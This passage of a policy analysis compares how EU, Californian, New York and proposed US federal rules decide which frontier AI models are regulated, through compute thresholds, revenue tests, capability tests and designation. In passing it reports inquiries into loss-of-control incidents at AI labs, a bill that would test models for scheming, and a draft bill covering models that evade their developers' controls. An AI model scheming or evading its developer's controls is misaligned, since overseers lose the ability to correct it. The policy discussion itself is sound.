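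There is no clear public sign that the Commission had designated a model below the threshold by late 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts during the year before it gained its full powers. But it appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, near the end of that year. Since August 2, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When the panel met on November 23, it was still deciding on its initial work, though its members had contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries into recent loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel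 holds second regular meeting* mentions these inquiries and some first enforcement actions, but no alert or designation.

The low threshold also makes the designation power less necessary. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25, and that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. The more urgent complaint in Europe is thus that the law covers too many models, though some strong models, probably including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, fall below the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the capability provisions would be the only way to cover the efficient Claude models of 2026.

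### Self-assessment or designation

SB 1047's clause and the European power both rest on equivalence to stronger models, but they give the first decision to different people.

| | SB 1047's clause, April 2024 | EU designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, subject to challenge in court | The European Commission |
| When | Before training, from a forecast | When the Commission has evidence about the model |
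| Standard | A 10^26 model of 2024 | The most advanced models of the day, on the Act's wording |
| Evidence | Common general benchmarks | Seven criteria, including benchmarks and reach |
| Who bears the uncertainty | The developer | Mostly the Commission |

The last row matters most to small companies. "Equivalent" is no more precise than "similar", but a vague word does less harm when a public body has to apply it to a named model before any duty begins. A start-up in Europe must still assess its own model, because the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its operation count. This part of the Act is much like California's self-assessed capability test, but the Commission can step in when a provider assesses its model wrongly or fails to notify.

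Designation also has drawbacks. An agency knows far less about a model than its developer does, and the Commission must justify each designation separately, whereas SB 1047's clause would have applied to every qualifying model at once. If a company publishes a dangerous model for download and the Commission takes four months to designate it, people can copy the model throughout that time. Designation also requires enough expert staff, whom a state would find harder to recruit than the EU would.

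The two standards would also diverge over time. SB 1047's clause would have indefinitely covered a dangerous model that matched the best of 2024. Under the Act's wording, the same model becomes harder to designate on capability each year, because the most advanced models keep improving.

### Compute first, then tests

A hybrid would let compute decide who has to test and let the results decide what else the developer must do. Arnold and Bernardo recommended the pairing to California's expert group but left the details open. One version would work like this:

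1. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations tests it for a published list of dangerous abilities, during training and before release.
2. If the tests and supporting evidence rule those abilities out, the developer publishes the results and has no further duties.
3. If they don't, the developer must have suitable safeguards in place before it releases the model.

The developer knows from its training plan that it will have to test, without having to predict the scores. Since crossing the threshold brings only a testing duty, legislators can set it lower than one that brings every duty at once. They can't lower it indefinitely, because testing adds a larger percentage to the cost of smaller training runs. Suppose a full set of tests costs $1 million. At October 2026 rental prices, training a model with 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic costs about $190 million, so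 the tests add half a percent. At 10^25 operations they add about 5 percent, and at 10^24 more than 50 percent.

The table applies three designs to hypothetical models, each from a different company with $2 billion in revenue and no other large model.

| Model | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations, can help make a biological weapon | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties | Tests, then safeguards |
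| 2 × 10^26 operations, no dangerous ability | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties unless the provider proves an exception | Tests only |
| 6 × 10^25 operations, can help make a biological weapon | No duties | Systemic-risk duties | Tests, then safeguards |
| 7 × 10^24 operations, can help make a biological weapon | No duties | Duties if its capabilities are high-impact or the Commission designates it | No duties |

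The hybrid is weakest on the fourth model, and legislators could partly fix this in two ways. They could require tests of any model, however small, that a developer distilled from one that had already shown a dangerous ability. This fits Arnold and Bernardo's suggestion that similar models can share paperwork but that rules against specific dangers may have to apply to distilled copies. The requirement would cover a laboratory's own small models but not small models that others trained independently. For those, the law could let an agency order tests of a named model after an incident or a surprising benchmark score. Such an order would be milder than a European designation, because the developer would have no further duties if the tests ruled out a danger.

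Someone also has to decide whether a developer has passed the second step. Arnold and Bernardo describe three options for exemptions in general: the company's own word, a certificate from a third party, or a regulator's approval. Relying on the company's word would cost the least but brings back the problem of weak testing. Requiring a regulator's approval could delay releases if the regulator is short of staff. A certificate from an independent tester therefore looks like the best compromise, provided that the company can't choose the most lenient one. Exemptions can also be temporary, which would suit AI models because users often discover after release that a model can do more with better instructions or tools.

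LawAI describes another element, novelty, that could keep the testing manageable. American law bars companies from making a new chemical substance without a license, and counts a substance as new if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. A frontier law could similarly focus on models whose abilities regulators don't yet understand, and drop some tests once regulators have seen many models of the same kind. It should not drop the safeguards for a model already known to be dangerous, because a familiar model can still help someone make a weapon.

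## Have later American proposals used capability-based triggers?

The main federal frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026 define a frontier model by the same threshold as California and New York, 10^26 training operations. The federal definitions have no clause for models of equivalent capability and no test for distilled models. The clearest capability-based trigger in recent American policy comes from President Trump, who told officials in June 2026 to identify frontier models by how well they can attack computer systems. Developers may choose whether to take part.

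### Three bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarizes the bill, which covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would have to start its testing program within 90 days of enactment, and companies that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The tests would look for signs of loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

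This approach is close to a hybrid trigger. The government would do the testing, so developers couldn't deliberately test badly, but it would never test models below the threshold.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It copies SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and adds a lower revenue threshold. A company that trains a frontier model counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million that year. A start-up with a frontier model and no customers would therefore have no duties under the draft, whereas it has at least the basic duties in California.

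The draft immediately drew criticism, mostly on other points. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups, safety advocates and congressional Democrats objected to its limits on state laws, while Republicans worried about innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry complaints about audits and data sharing.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They kept the operation count but replaced the company tests. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, now has basic duties regardless of revenue. A "large" frontier developer must meet two conditions over the preceding 36 months:

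revenue > $50 million, **and** AI development spending ≥ $1 billion

The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large ones must also let a licensed verification organization judge whether their precautions are adequate.

Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so it is much broader than the final training run that New York's original spending test counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger for regulating companies instead of models also used $1 billion, but it covered a single year and did not require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

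The table applies SB 53 and the two House texts to four hypothetical companies whose revenue and spending stay the same for three years.

| Company | SB 53 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a 3 × 10^26 model, earning $40 million and spending $500 million on AI a year | Basic duties | No duties | Large developer's duties |
| The same laboratory, earning $5 million a year | Basic duties | No duties | Basic duties |
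| Retailer with a 1.2 × 10^26 model, earning $50 billion and spending $100 million on AI a year | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Laboratory whose largest model used 9 × 10^25, earning $20 billion and spending $10 billion on AI a year | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The RAISE Act's sponsors wanted their spending test to reach companies with rich investors and few customers, like the first laboratory. The FRONTIER Act covers that laboratory unless it earns almost nothing. None of the three texts covers the last laboratory, though its model might be the best of the four.

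The FRONTIER Act also responds faster to growth, because it recalculates both totals on the first day of each month. The laboratory in the earlier example, whose revenue is $15 million in January 2026 and grows by 10 percent a month, comes under SB 53's full duties in January 2028. Its total revenue passes the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold by the end of April 2026. If the Act had been in force and the laboratory had also spent $1 billion on AI, it would have become a large developer on May 1, 2026, which is 20 months earlier than under SB 53.

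The definition of "affiliate" in both House texts may need repair. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent company that owns the developer directly, along with the parent's revenue.

### A threshold that officials could only raise

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and set each at the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude others.

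The bill requires the official to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower an operation count. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, the threshold should be below that figure under the bill's own criterion, but the official would have no power to set it that low.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company below the thresholds would know that no regulator could later bring it under the law. Wiener offered start-ups similar certainty in 2024 by fixing SB 1047's $100 million cost floor, but he let a state agency raise or lower the operation count. The FRONTIER Act would fix the operation count too, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a more efficient generation of models.

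Capability matters only once a model's training compute has passed 10^26 operations. As under SB 53, a large developer must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess its frontier models against them, but it doesn't have to assess models trained with less compute.

### The executive order's classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no operation count, training cost or revenue figure.

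The agencies had 60 days to set up the process and a voluntary framework around it. The framework has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive early access.

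This is a true capability-based trigger, so it could cover the efficient Claude models of 2026 that fall below the state threshold. President Biden's 2023 order also defined its models largely by capability, but its reporting duty depended on interim thresholds for computing operations. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the new order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

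Keeping the benchmarks secret protects them from leaks but leaves companies without a public rule to check their models against. Letting developers ask whether a model qualifies can work in a voluntary scheme, where a company that guesses wrong has broken no law, but it would be harder to defend in a statute with fines.

The trigger is also narrow because it tests only cyber skills. It would not cover a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking. Limiting the test to cyber skills probably made it easier to design, since NSA staff can check directly whether a model breaks into a test system, while nobody can safely run a full test of whether it helps someone release a pathogen.

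The order expressly rules out creating a mandatory license or preclearance, but lawyers have questioned how voluntary participation is. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. It also notes that the 30-day window replaced an earlier plan for 90 days.

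### Official discretion compared with a trigger in law

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare describes this in its October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The executive order can't have been the legal basis, since it authorizes no mandatory licensing. The department singled out the company's most advanced models, which suggests that capability mattered, but the use of export controls doesn't show which ability, if any, worried officials or what level they considered too high.

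If officials did act on capability, they used their discretion rather than a capability-based trigger like one a legislature might enact. A statutory trigger applies to every developer whose model meets it, and a company can read it in advance and argue in court that its model falls outside it. An official with discretion can act on one company's model and leave a rival's equally capable model alone. Discretion helps in an emergency because it is fast and can reach a small model that no drafter anticipated. But a developer deciding whether to spend money on safeguards can't plan around it, and neither can a customer whose software depends on the model.

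The FRONTIER Act would partly replace this discretion with a legal standard. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court.

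No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground. Because the bill defines a frontier model by its operation count, officials would need a written finding to stop a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Neither the new emergency power nor the new protections would apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, though officials would keep whatever discretion they already had over it.

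The standard also involves more than capability, because whether a risk is imminent depends partly on who can access the model and whether anyone intends to misuse it.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has pressed Congress for stronger federal rules since June 2026, and its proposals use capability in different ways. Its June framework selected models by training compute. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, and let the government block deployments that posed catastrophic risks.

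In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic told Politico that the draft put the June framework into legislative form. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

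The danger test in this draft restricted the government, whereas SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause extended the law to more models. Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. He cited Assemblymember Alex Bores and Ketan Ramakrishnan among the critics. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

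*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the industry's overall pace. Most of these duties would apply to "frontier" models or companies, and the government could block a release or training run that presented an unacceptable risk.

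Amodei's proposed speed limit comes closest to a capability-based trigger. He suggested a waiting period for a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", during which its developer couldn't use it to improve future models (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

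A waiting period starts once a model exists, so it avoids the forecasting that SB 1047's clause required. But "significantly greater" is vague in the same way "similar" was, and a law would also have to specify which model to compare against. Suppose the law set the threshold at a 10-point gain on a combined index of benchmarks, and a company trained three models, each 6 points better than the last. None of them would have to wait if each were compared with its immediate predecessor, but the second would if it were compared with the model the company started from, because it is 12 points ahead.

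Under its voluntary version, Anthropic waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research on more capable ones, so it doesn't have to decide whether the improvement was significant. A statute could do the same, but it would also delay models that are barely better than the old ones.

Controlling the industry's pace would require a measure of capability even more. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems "above a specified capability level", so someone would have to set that level. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it, and warned that without an answer policymakers would adopt a flawed version.

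According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the essay met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had wanted SB 1047 to stay stronger, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei opens by asserting, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Would federal law displace the state definitions?

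The Trump administration has sought to have Congress preempt, or override, state AI laws. It has also told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, so the state definitions stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

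The June draft had a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models. Cor Summit (2026) describes it as preempting such laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower in subject. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

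The effect on state laws depends on the meaning of "new". If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, the main duties in all three state laws would cease to apply. The sponsors' stated aim supports this reading. If it means obligations enacted after the federal law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force unchanged, but California might be unable to lower its threshold to 10^25 operations or add a capability test, because either change would impose duties on developers that had none. California would then have to keep its threshold of 10^26 operations even if training became more efficient.

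On the first reading, the state definitions would remain law but have far fewer uses. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas, so a court might still need California's definition of a frontier developer to decide which employees they cover. Within the three areas, the bill would not let states add stricter rules, as a national floor normally would, although PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* calls the bill a national floor.

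Even without preemption, a federal definition would influence California's because of SB 53's rule on aligning recommendations with federal law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California's Department of Technology would have to consider replacing the state's revenue test with one that combines revenue and spending. The Act contains no capability-based trigger that the department could copy.

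*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's leaked October draft would have preempted some state rules.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. At the end of November, Stanton described federal AI legislation as largely stalled. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats then take control of both houses, and a spokesperson for Senator Chuck Schumer has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some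 Republicans might now cooperate. Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce their bill, and could then reconsider its 10^26 threshold and the rule that officials can only raise it.
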